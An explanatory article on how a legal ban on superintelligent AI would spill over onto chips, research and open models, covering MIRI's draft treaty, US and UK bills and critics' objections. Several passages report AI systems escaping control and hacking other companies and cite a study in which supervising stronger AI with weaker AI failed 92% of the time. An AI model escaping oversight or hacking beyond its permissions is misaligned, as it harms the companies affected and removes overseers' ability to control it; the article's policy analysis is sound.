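# Collateral restrictions on computing hardware, research and open science from an AI prohibition

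## What an AI prohibition would restrict, and who proposes one

An AI prohibition is a legal ban on building artificial intelligence systems beyond a stated level of training or ability. It usually targets artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a ban mostly restricts what developers build next and may leave systems that people already use in service. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who presented such a bill in the US in September 2026, told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

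Supporters want a ban because they think nobody knows how to control a system smarter than its makers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California, drafted a treaty in November 2025. Its *Summary* of the treaty opens with the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Politicians who agree tend to point to recent incidents. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced the US bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies. Some people in the industry are also alarmed. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, the Associated Press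 reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

How a ban would burden people who have no wish to build a superintelligence depends on how AI systems are made. This is a separate question from whether the ban's proponents are right.

### Training, running and counting operations

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A small model has about a billion of them, and the largest have far more. In training, a computer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts the next token, and the computer then adjusts every weight slightly to make the next prediction more accurate. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Running the model is separate from training, and the computer uses the finished weights to produce an answer without changing them.

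Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. This total is the training compute. For language models of the usual design there is a good rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations needed per parameter for each token of training text. Passing a token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working backwards from the error to find how much each weight contributed to it takes about twice as many, or 4 more. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

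The chips that do this arithmetic are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. Manufacturers first sold them for video game graphics, and scientists use them for simulations. Policy proposals often measure hardware against one data-centre chip, the Nvidia H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Any collection of hardware with that speed counts as one H100-equivalent. A single H100 at full rated speed would train the small model above in about 34 hours, but real training runs are well below the rated speed, so several days is more realistic. MIRI puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a hobbyist could train the same model at home in weeks. By the estimate MIRI uses, about 30 frontier models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each by 2025, beginning with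 OpenAI's GPT-4. Each of those runs used more than 80,000 times the compute of the small model.

Running a model takes only 2 operations per parameter per token, so a 500-token answer from the small model takes about 10¹² operations, roughly a hundred-millionth of what its training took. A limit on training compute therefore does not stop people from running models that have already been trained.

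### Why a ban reaches chips, research and released software

A model's abilities depend on its developer's chips, methods and data. Within limits, more of one can make up for less of another, so a government has trouble keeping abilities below a set level with a single rule.

Chips are the natural place to start a prohibition because they are physical and few companies make them. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Software has no such bottleneck, which is why prohibition proposals include a compute cap, a legal limit on training compute or on how many chips anyone may hold together without monitoring. This creates a problem for other users, because a cluster that could train a language model could also model proteins or forecast the weather. An inspector would have to examine the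 cluster to find out which it is doing.

A fixed compute cap also becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute (algorithmic progress). To illustrate, if the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after ten years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce what had once taken about 10²⁷, and an unchanged cap would be a thousand times looser. Regulators could respond by lowering the cap, which would cover smaller and smaller computers, or by slowing the research itself. MIRI's draft provides for both. A technical body could revise the thresholds, and states would prohibit or monitor some work on more efficient training and better AI chips, so the restrictions would reach university departments as well as data centres.

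Released software is even harder to restrict. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and once thousands of people have copies, a rule about future chips won't stop them from using it. They can also train it further with a fraction of the original compute. A ban meant to limit what people can do with AI, and not only who may build large new systems, has to specify how to treat those copies and the free tools for running and modifying them.

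Data gets less attention in the proposals. Ordinary text is so widely available that a rule against holding it would be unenforceable. The draft UK bill described below would instead require developers to filter their training data to reduce material that teaches skills such as hacking.

### The intended cost and the collateral cost

Supporters of an AI prohibition openly accept that, if it works, it will prevent stronger general AI and the cures, discoveries and profits those systems would have brought. This loss may be very large, but it is intended, because the purpose of the law is to forgo those systems. Collateral losses are those that fall on activities the prohibition was not meant to stop.

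An AI prohibition could harm two drug-design laboratories in different ways. The first had hoped to hand its work to next year's more capable general model, which the ban prevents anyone from building, so its loss is part of the ban's intended effect. The second runs molecular simulations on GPUs and has never trained a language model, but it must now wait four months for an inspector to approve its new cluster. That delay is collateral, and so is the loss of a lawful project on efficient algorithms that a graduate student drops because the university's lawyers are nervous. An estimate of side effects will be too high if it includes the missing general model, and too low if it counts only the activities the statute names, because it then leaves out the student's project.

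A single restriction can have both intended and collateral effects. More efficient chips would help people train forbidden systems, but they would also cut electricity bills for hospitals and weather services that use them. If a ban deliberately slows research into such chips, the resulting higher bills are a collateral effect.

### Proposals and their status in December 2026

None of the four efforts below had taken legal effect by early December 2026.

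MIRI has drafted a model treaty between the United States and China that other countries would later join. It would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP and move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, into monitored facilities. No government has signed it. MIRI does not expect states to adopt it directly and outlines smaller steps that could come first, such as sharing information about large training runs.

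In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill did not yet have a number and was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump, speaking at the United Nations that week, repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Democrats won back Congress in November, but the new members do not sit until January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could still veto it.

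Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill a little earlier, on 8 September, under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the campaign group ControlAI, defines the forbidden system as an AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The US sponsors' tests include human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, while MIRI's draft relies chiefly on FLOP. The choice of test matters for side effects because an inspector can estimate a training run's FLOP before it begins, but nobody can be sure what a system can do until somebody has built it.

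ControlAI's draft addresses that difficulty by also covering what it calls precursors, which would affect many people who are not building superintelligence. Designated suppliers of AI computing power would have to keep a register of their customers, how much computing power each one uses and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. Deliberately working on automating AI research would be a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment. A defendant charged with intentionally developing a forbidden system, or helping others to develop one, could not plead that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". On conviction, a court would have to order the forfeiture of relevant weights, source code, hardware and research records, and normally their destruction.

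The same draft counts only computing hardware designed or configured primarily for AI, which would seem to leave out an ordinary gaming PC. Ministers who set precautions for developers would have to show Parliament why the rules restrict no more than the threat requires, and review that reasoning at least every six months.

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government declined to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, but did not rule out narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to change the government's position. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) gave 13 November as the date of the bill's second reading, its first full debate. The bill's prospects are poor. Private members' bills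 very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

In October, ministers proposed a clause that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). On 30 November, Burnham called for an international agreement on four "guardrails", which include human control and independent checks on developers but not a ban (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

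The fourth effort is a lawsuit. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They argue that developing superintelligence is an unlawful business practice under California's Unfair Competition Law. A day later no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). One of the plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, did not endorse the Sanders and Casar ban in September, when its chief executive asked for a "more measured approach". A court order would be narrower than a statute in one respect, because it would bind only the companies in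 the case and not chip buyers, universities or other developers.

### Three views of the side costs

There are roughly three views on these side effects. MIRI and others who favour a ban think lawmakers can draw the restrictions narrowly, with thresholds above household use and exemptions for fields such as medicine, and that the remaining harm is worth accepting. Their opponents expect better methods to lead regulators to lower the thresholds and extend enforcement to laboratories, journals and homes, until the ban does more harm than it prevents. Others would restrict only the few companies that train the largest models.

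They disagree about matters of fact as much as about values:

- whether a compute cap can stay above the graphics cards in home computers as methods improve
- how much supercomputing, cloud computing and chip research would get caught up in monitoring
- whether a statute can separate forbidden AI research from the rest of computer science, so that a researcher can tell in advance which side a project is on
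- whether governments could ban the publication of machine-learning methods, and what that would do to the field
- what earlier controls on nuclear physics and cryptography did to the academics who lived under them, and what measured losses other research restrictions have caused
- what happens to open-source tools and to models that people have already downloaded
- how much surveillance a government would need to check that people obey

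## The case that the restrictions can be narrow and are worth their cost

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, who drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building one, start from a weaker premise. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they hold that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so a reader can think the book is probably wrong and still accept their case.

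They also think a halt can leave most computing alone. Their draft would let people keep using existing AI models, and they hope its research restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI.

### What the draft agreement forbids and allows

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Member states would track new AI chips from the factory onwards. Big data centres would be monitored but could stay where they are and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters above the 16-chip limit might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely. If a country or company tried to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force.

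The training rules depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless officials grant a carve-out |
| Further training of an existing model, up to 10²³ FLOP | Allowed, with approval above 10²² |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited, unless officials grant a carve-out |

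At the earlier example's ratio of 20 tokens of text per parameter, 10²² FLOP is enough to train a model with about 9 billion parameters, and 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for about 90 billion. A run at the upper limit costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Some well-known models of 2025 had already exceeded that limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. Under the draft, anyone could keep running these two models, but training a replacement for either from scratch would be prohibited.

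Lawful developers would face most of the friction in the middle band. A developer would have to show officials all its training code and data and estimate the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an official whitelist, and the Technical Body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treated 30 days without an official response as approval, although the agency could extend the period as often as it liked. The November 2025 draft has no such default, so a university group planning a medium-sized run could not count on an answer by any particular date.

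The separate cap on further training exists because governments cannot recall open-weight models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which likely have public weights, and think governments can still prevent large changes to these models.

Research on a specific use, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis, is "permitted and encouraged" in the text, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Training runs above the limits are less protected. The Technical Body may exempt them for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other work that its director judges safe, but it doesn't have to, and either Washington or Beijing could veto the exemption.

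Scher and colleagues considered harsher designs, such as destroying the world's AI chips. This would give other countries much more warning if somebody broke the agreement, since the offender would first have to build a chip industry. They rejected it because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough, and because the chips are useful. However, MIRI's stated position is broader than the draft. MIRI calls for stopping all AI development until researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend.

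### Why they set the limit low

The draft limits FLOP because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. But nobody knows how many FLOP a superintelligence would take. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point by comparing two possible mistakes. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, also on the book's website, they suppose that the law limits individuals to eight unmonitored H100s. If that is stricter than necessary, they say, a few people make slower progress on interesting projects, but hardly anyone would notice, because nine of the chips would cost at least $270,000. If the limit is too loose, "everyone dies". They concede that something would be lost, but they don't think it is worth trying to find exactly how large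 a data centre can get before it becomes dangerous.

MIRI's governance team sees a greater loss from caution, saying that a training limit set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". The two statements are compatible because they concern different limits. A cap on privately owned chips affects a few rich hobbyists and small laboratories, whereas a cap on training denies everyone the stronger models that developers would otherwise build. Under the distinction drawn earlier, most of the loss from a training cap is intended.

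Awkwardly, the asymmetry doesn't determine how low the limit should be. If 10²⁴ FLOP is safer than 10²⁵, then 10²³ is presumably safer still, and the same reasoning supports lowering the limit for as long as the remaining risk outweighs the extra burden. The draft goes no lower because of practical judgements that models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far looked harmless, that hobbyists shouldn't break the law by accident, and that small clusters are hard to find. Some of these judgements could change, and if a model of that size ever looked dangerous, the argument would support a lower limit.

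### Why they would restrict research as well

Scher and colleagues give three reasons why continued research would undermine a cap on training compute.

One problem is the steady algorithmic progress described earlier, estimated at about threefold a year. The minimum size of cluster that inspectors must watch falls at the same rate, but because the decline is steady, they get some warning.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, which matches nearly two years of ordinary progress. Google researchers published it in 2017, and in *Why a research ban?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares trace the whole wave of language models to that paper. They don't know whether the next dangerous step is one breakthrough away or five. A comparable jump under the agreement could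 make the limits obsolete before officials had time to react.

Finally, somebody might find a different way to build AI. Today's systems need enormous amounts of compute, but the human brain learns from far less data, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. Inspectors who count chips would be very unlikely to catch a project that needed few of them.

The case for restricting research is partly about civil liberties. If methods kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous systems, and a government that still wanted to prevent this would have to monitor those computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and say it would certainly not be "morally desirable". They would rather restrict a small profession now. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable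 AI, compared with the billions who own computers.

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that restrictions are cheaper and less intrusive if governments prepare early. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train an advanced model, but only a few to run it. As long as no existing model is catastrophically dangerous, inspectors can concentrate on large training clusters and leave users alone. Once such a model exists, they would have to watch small clusters too, and they could never be sure that every copy was gone. Barnett also thinks any attempt to restrain AI for more than a few months would need some limits on research.

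### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope the restrictions can be narrow, but accept that these must be "somewhat broad within AI". Researchers across machine learning would therefore face some uncertainty about what they may do, even if chemists and climate scientists did not. Scher and colleagues also admit that their legal definition of AI may be too broad and needs work so that it doesn't cover spellcheckers.

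They acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI abilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They accept that governments could abuse some of the powers involved, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny.

Earlier bans had an easier target. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty proposal, compares AI with CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol. The CFC market was worth about $10 billion at the time, far less than the AI chip business. The talk also concedes that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful, which makes it hard to ban the danger and keep the usefulness.

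### The argument as an expected-cost comparison

None of these concessions settles the matter for MIRI, because it weighs them against the possible death of everyone. Some invented numbers show how this works and what it depends on. Let *p* be the chance that advanced AI kills everyone if nobody stops it. Let *w* be the chance that a ban holds for as long as it has to, and *u* the chance that people then use the time to remove the danger. If a failed ban leaves the risk where it was, the ban lowers the chance of extinction by

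*p* × *w* × *u*

Multiplying the reduction in extinction risk by the 8 billion people alive today gives the expected number of lives saved. Counting future generations would make the figure far larger, but the comparison doesn't depend on them.

| Assumption | *p* | *w* | *u* | Cut in risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 200 million |
| Higher risk | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 1 billion |
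| Lower risk | 1% | 50% | 50% | 0.25% | 20 million |
| Ban rarely holds | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.5% | 40 million |
| Time mostly wasted | 10% | 50% | 5% | 0.25% | 20 million |

About 60 million people die each year. If the ban lasts 20 years and stronger AI would have prevented one death in 20 over that period, 60 million people would die for lack of the cures and other benefits it would have brought. On these figures, the ban passes easily in the starting case and fails in the last three rows. If delays to lawful medical research caused another 100,000 deaths a year, the total would rise to 62 million, but none of the results would change. The side effects would decide the matter only if they were much larger than this or the other figures were much closer together.

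However large *p* is, the comparison justifies a restriction only if the restriction makes the ban more likely to work. Delaying a weather service's new computer for four months saves no lives if an inspector could have cleared it in a week.

**The size of the risk.** Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, as Gioino reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They also cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, though such a catastrophe could leave survivors. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.1%, but otherwise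 accepts the starting case, would expect the ban to save only 2 million lives and would reject it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a law against publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses more cautiously that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's worth of advances would take 10 to 100 years. Scher also cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to develop about half the innovations behind two leading models, and he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Confirming that an idea works at full scale takes far more chips, which would make a secret project easier to spot.

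AI systems that do research are a harder problem. The threat of prison deters people, but a hidden project could run many copies of such a system with very few people. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Barnett promises that existing models can stay in use without monitoring, but only if they are not catastrophically dangerous, and he counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a harmful successor. If Scher is right about the timing, some existing models would fail that test on the day the agreement began, so the promise would not cover them. Models have also become more capable since the 2025 draft. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien write in their anniversary post on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) that an Anthropic model had reached the hacking ability of a nation state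 by March 2026. The longer governments wait, the less narrow the restrictions can be.

A failed ban might also leave people worse off than no ban. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that favours building the ability to restrain AI, warns of a political backlash and of "overhangs", in which progress builds up unused and then arrives before society has had time to adapt.

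The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

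A freeze could slow the safety research it is meant to make time for, because researchers study the most capable models they can get and increasingly use them as assistants. Some AI companies hope to have AI do much of alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that this requires the early systems to be either trustworthy or controllable, and they would not rely on either. More capable systems would be better at the research, but building them is the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. Their draft agreement lets officials exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, so the pace of safety research would depend partly on how freely officials granted exemptions.

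## The case that the restrictions would spread and cost more than they save

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was among the first to object when Sanders and Casar announced their bill. In ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), he called a ban a profound mistake, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families, while the worst dangers remain speculative. He prefers audits of high-risk systems and incident monitoring, a position ITIF set out nine months earlier in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025). Most of the losses he lists would come from never building the stronger systems, which is what the ban intends.

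Other opponents say more about collateral costs, arguing that controls would have to tighten as methods improve, that any workable definition would cover harmless systems, and that outsiders could not check closed research. A supporter of a ban can respond with evidence that it would do less harm, or that AI is more dangerous, than these opponents claim. Such evidence would not answer the remaining objection, that people have a right to compute, study and publish regardless of how the costs and benefits compare.

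### Controls that have to tighten

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause becomes harder to enforce every year because training hardware gets cheaper and smaller. From 2006 to 2021, the GPU computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money buys 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

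Algorithmic progress comes on top of this. Suppose that in 2025 a developer needed 16 H100s, the limit in MIRI's draft, to train a dangerous model. The hardware would have cost about $500,000. Over five years, Belrose's trend would cut the price of that much computing by a factor of 4. If the compute needed for the same model also fell threefold a year, it would drop by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Together the two trends would cut the hardware cost by a factor of 972, to about $500, which many households could afford.

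This is one of MIRI's reasons for restricting research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of its former speed, five years would bring only half a year's progress at the old rate, a factor of about 1.7. The hardware would then cost about $72,000, even if chips kept improving as before.

Both sides think a fixed limit on chips will not hold by itself. Supporters conclude that governments should restrict research early, while the burden still falls on a small profession. Opponents conclude that a ban must eventually reach either homes or universities. That is a sound objection to anyone who promises a ban that touches only large data centres, but it doesn't show that the wider ban would do more harm than it prevents. A government could also leave its limit unchanged and accept that the ban will weaken, which might be good enough if it only wanted a few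 years' delay.

Belrose thinks the end of a pause could be dangerous too. If chips improve for ten years while nobody may train larger models, developers could afford runs 16 times as large on the day the pause ends. They might then skip several generations of models that safety researchers would otherwise have tested one by one. Lifting the limits gradually would help, but she doubts politicians would manage it. Her argument assumes a pause that leaves chip research alone and binds only some countries. MIRI's draft would let less unused computing power build up, because it would bind both the United States and China and slow work on better AI chips, but it would also restrict more people.

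### Definitions that catch harmless systems

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated a ban on superintelligence in late 2025 with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The institute had just published a statement calling for a ban until there was strong public support for superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. In the debate, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball described a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up science, including AI research, and writes better code than anyone alive. He expected something like it by about 2030 and saw nothing inherently dangerous in it, but he worried that a statute defining superintelligence would probably ban it.

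The wording of the US bill gives him some support. In their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that matches people across a broad range of tasks or "can easily be modified" to do so. A developer would therefore have to know what other people could turn a model into. The libertarian magazine Reason reads the bill as covering leading models already in use.

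Tegmark replied that a law doesn't need to define superintelligence. Legislators could name the harms they won't accept, such as help for terrorists making biological weapons, and require companies to convince independent experts that the risk is small enough. He gave the example of nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Ball pointed out that this is a licensing system and no longer a ban. He also doubted that it would work for AI, because aviation regulators check parts against known standards, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, and nobody has equivalent standards for a system that can do almost anything.

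Ball also expects politics to widen the restrictions, whatever the law says. He would oppose a law that made the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he wouldn't worry about the verdicts. He thinks a panel of unions and other interested groups could easily block a useful model if it were asked whether the model might eliminate jobs or hurt the economy.

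Governments have already used discretionary powers over AI unevenly, according to Noble and McSherry (2026) in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group. The Trump administration cited security when it barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and the company temporarily shut the models down. Other models with similar hacking abilities faced no such controls. Noble and McSherry see the order as part of a campaign against a company that had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic spying. The order used export controls, but officials running a ban would have far more discretion.

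MIRI's FLOP limits leave less room for interpretation, but they cover harmless large training runs and can miss dangerous small ones. Belrose predicted that companies would exploit such rules by building models that stayed under the limit on paper but used their parameters more efficiently. None of the current proposals sets a limit that is both easy to apply and closely matched to the danger.

Some supporters think the worry is exaggerated for now. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who signed the institute's statement, notes that the statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, he argues, a reasonable prohibition would hardly affect AI development in that time. His argument works against Ball's objection only if the law bans superintelligence and not its possible precursors.

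### Research without outside checking

Belrose argues that safety researchers learn by trying an idea on a real model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Before OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on, so they worked on theory and toy problems. MIRI led much of this work and later admitted it had failed. Belrose expects a pause to bring another "winter", made worse by the need for officials to approve any safety project that might also make AI more capable.

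Her comparison is weaker than it was in 2023. Researchers under a halt today would still have models much stronger than GPT-4, the best available when she wrote. She also thought GPT-4 was already about as well aligned as anyone could imagine, but the escapes and hacking that Sanders' office cited in 2026 involved later systems. Supporters of a ban can reasonably treat those incidents as evidence of growing danger. The incidents also support her point about learning from real models, because nobody could have studied those failures in GPT-4.

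A ban would also change who does the research. Ball argues that nobody can establish whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. If only an officially approved group may do that, it would have a monopoly and might become a global cartel. Mowshowitz reports an exchange in which Ball said he would have stayed silent about a call never to build superintelligence, but was concerned about a ban lasting until somebody proved the technology safe, because he couldn't see how the necessary research would proceed.

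People who favour open models also fear that restrictions would concentrate power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), from the research and teaching group fast.ai, warned that controls on models themselves could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives a smaller example. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system, and it reversed course after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make. No ban was in force, so control of the most advanced AI can become concentrated without one.

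Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AI centralises power by default and that policy should avoid making this worse. Other companies could catch up if a ban stopped all the leading ones equally, but if it exempted one favoured laboratory, that laboratory would pull further ahead.

Tegmark wants outside scrutiny as well. He and three students calculated how often people would lose control of a superintelligence under a popular plan in which weaker AI systems help supervise stronger ones. Control failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. He invited anyone with a better method to publish it so others could look for mistakes. A ban could protect such publication if officials can tell work on controlling AI from work on improving it. Belrose thinks the two are almost inseparable, and if she is right, an exemption for safety research would be either very broad or nearly useless.

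### Which objections need the risk to be small

Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. If, as in the earlier example, a ban has even odds of holding and people have even odds of using the time well, the ban would save an expected 200,000 lives, far fewer than the 60 million assumed to die without stronger AI. Ball accepts that governments need something beyond lawsuits for extreme risks, because no company could pay for a catastrophe. His opposition to a ban therefore depends heavily on his low estimate.

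If the risk is 10%, the same ban would save 200 million lives. The lost benefits Castro describes would have to be more than three times as large as the example assumes to outweigh that. EFF (2023) likewise rejected the idea that AI regulation was needed to avoid catastrophe, and favoured rules for particular uses such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. That position also holds only if the risk is small. The same is true of the complaint about broad definitions, unless the blocked projects would have saved more than 140 million further lives.

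Objections that the ban wouldn't work are different, because they still matter when the starting risk of extinction is 10%. To make up for 60 million deaths, the ban must cut that risk by 0.75 percentage points. The chance that the ban holds, multiplied by the chance that people then use the time to remove the danger, must therefore be at least 7.5%. Cheaper hardware and hidden laboratories make the ban less likely to hold, and poorer safety research makes people less likely to use the time well. If each chance were 25%, their product would be 6.25%, and the ban would not make up for the deaths.

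Castro also warns that China will not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States does. That is a serious problem for a law that only the United States adopts, but it matters much less for a treaty that China has signed and inspectors can enforce. Tegmark thinks Beijing would restrain its companies anyway, because the Communist Party would never tolerate a system that could overthrow it. Part of his evidence is Elon Musk's account of a 2023 meeting with Chinese officials, which is weak support for such an important prediction.

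The other objection that can hold even at a 10% risk is that enforcement itself might lead to catastrophe. Belrose fears that the global institutions needed for a ban would make permanent tyranny more likely. If such a tyranny were as bad as extinction, the ban in the 10% example would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of tyranny by more than 1.75 percentage points. Nobody has a good way to estimate how much a ban would raise it. Ball, who considers tyranny the worst likely outcome, thinks licensing would make it more probable. Scher and colleagues think the present course is more dangerous, and if they are right, counting the risk of tyranny strengthens the case for a ban.

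### Rights that do not depend on the totals

Suppose that 1,000 students want to run experiments above a legal limit, and that one experiment might be dangerous. A cost-benefit analysis compares the expected harm from that experiment with the value of all the others. Someone who starts from rights asks why the other 999 students should lose the freedom to run theirs, and whether officials could find the dangerous experiment some other way.

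The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* cites increasing government proposals for far-reaching restrictions on private computing as a reason for the law. Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) derive a fundamental right to own and use computers from the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), the state may restrict lawful computing only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that burden fundamental rights.

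Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says a right-to-compute law reverses the burden of proof, so that innovators are presumed innocent until proven guilty, according to the institute's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. Ohio legislators have introduced such a bill. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* argues that universities and small firms need assurance that governments won't ban new code, chips or models just for being powerful.

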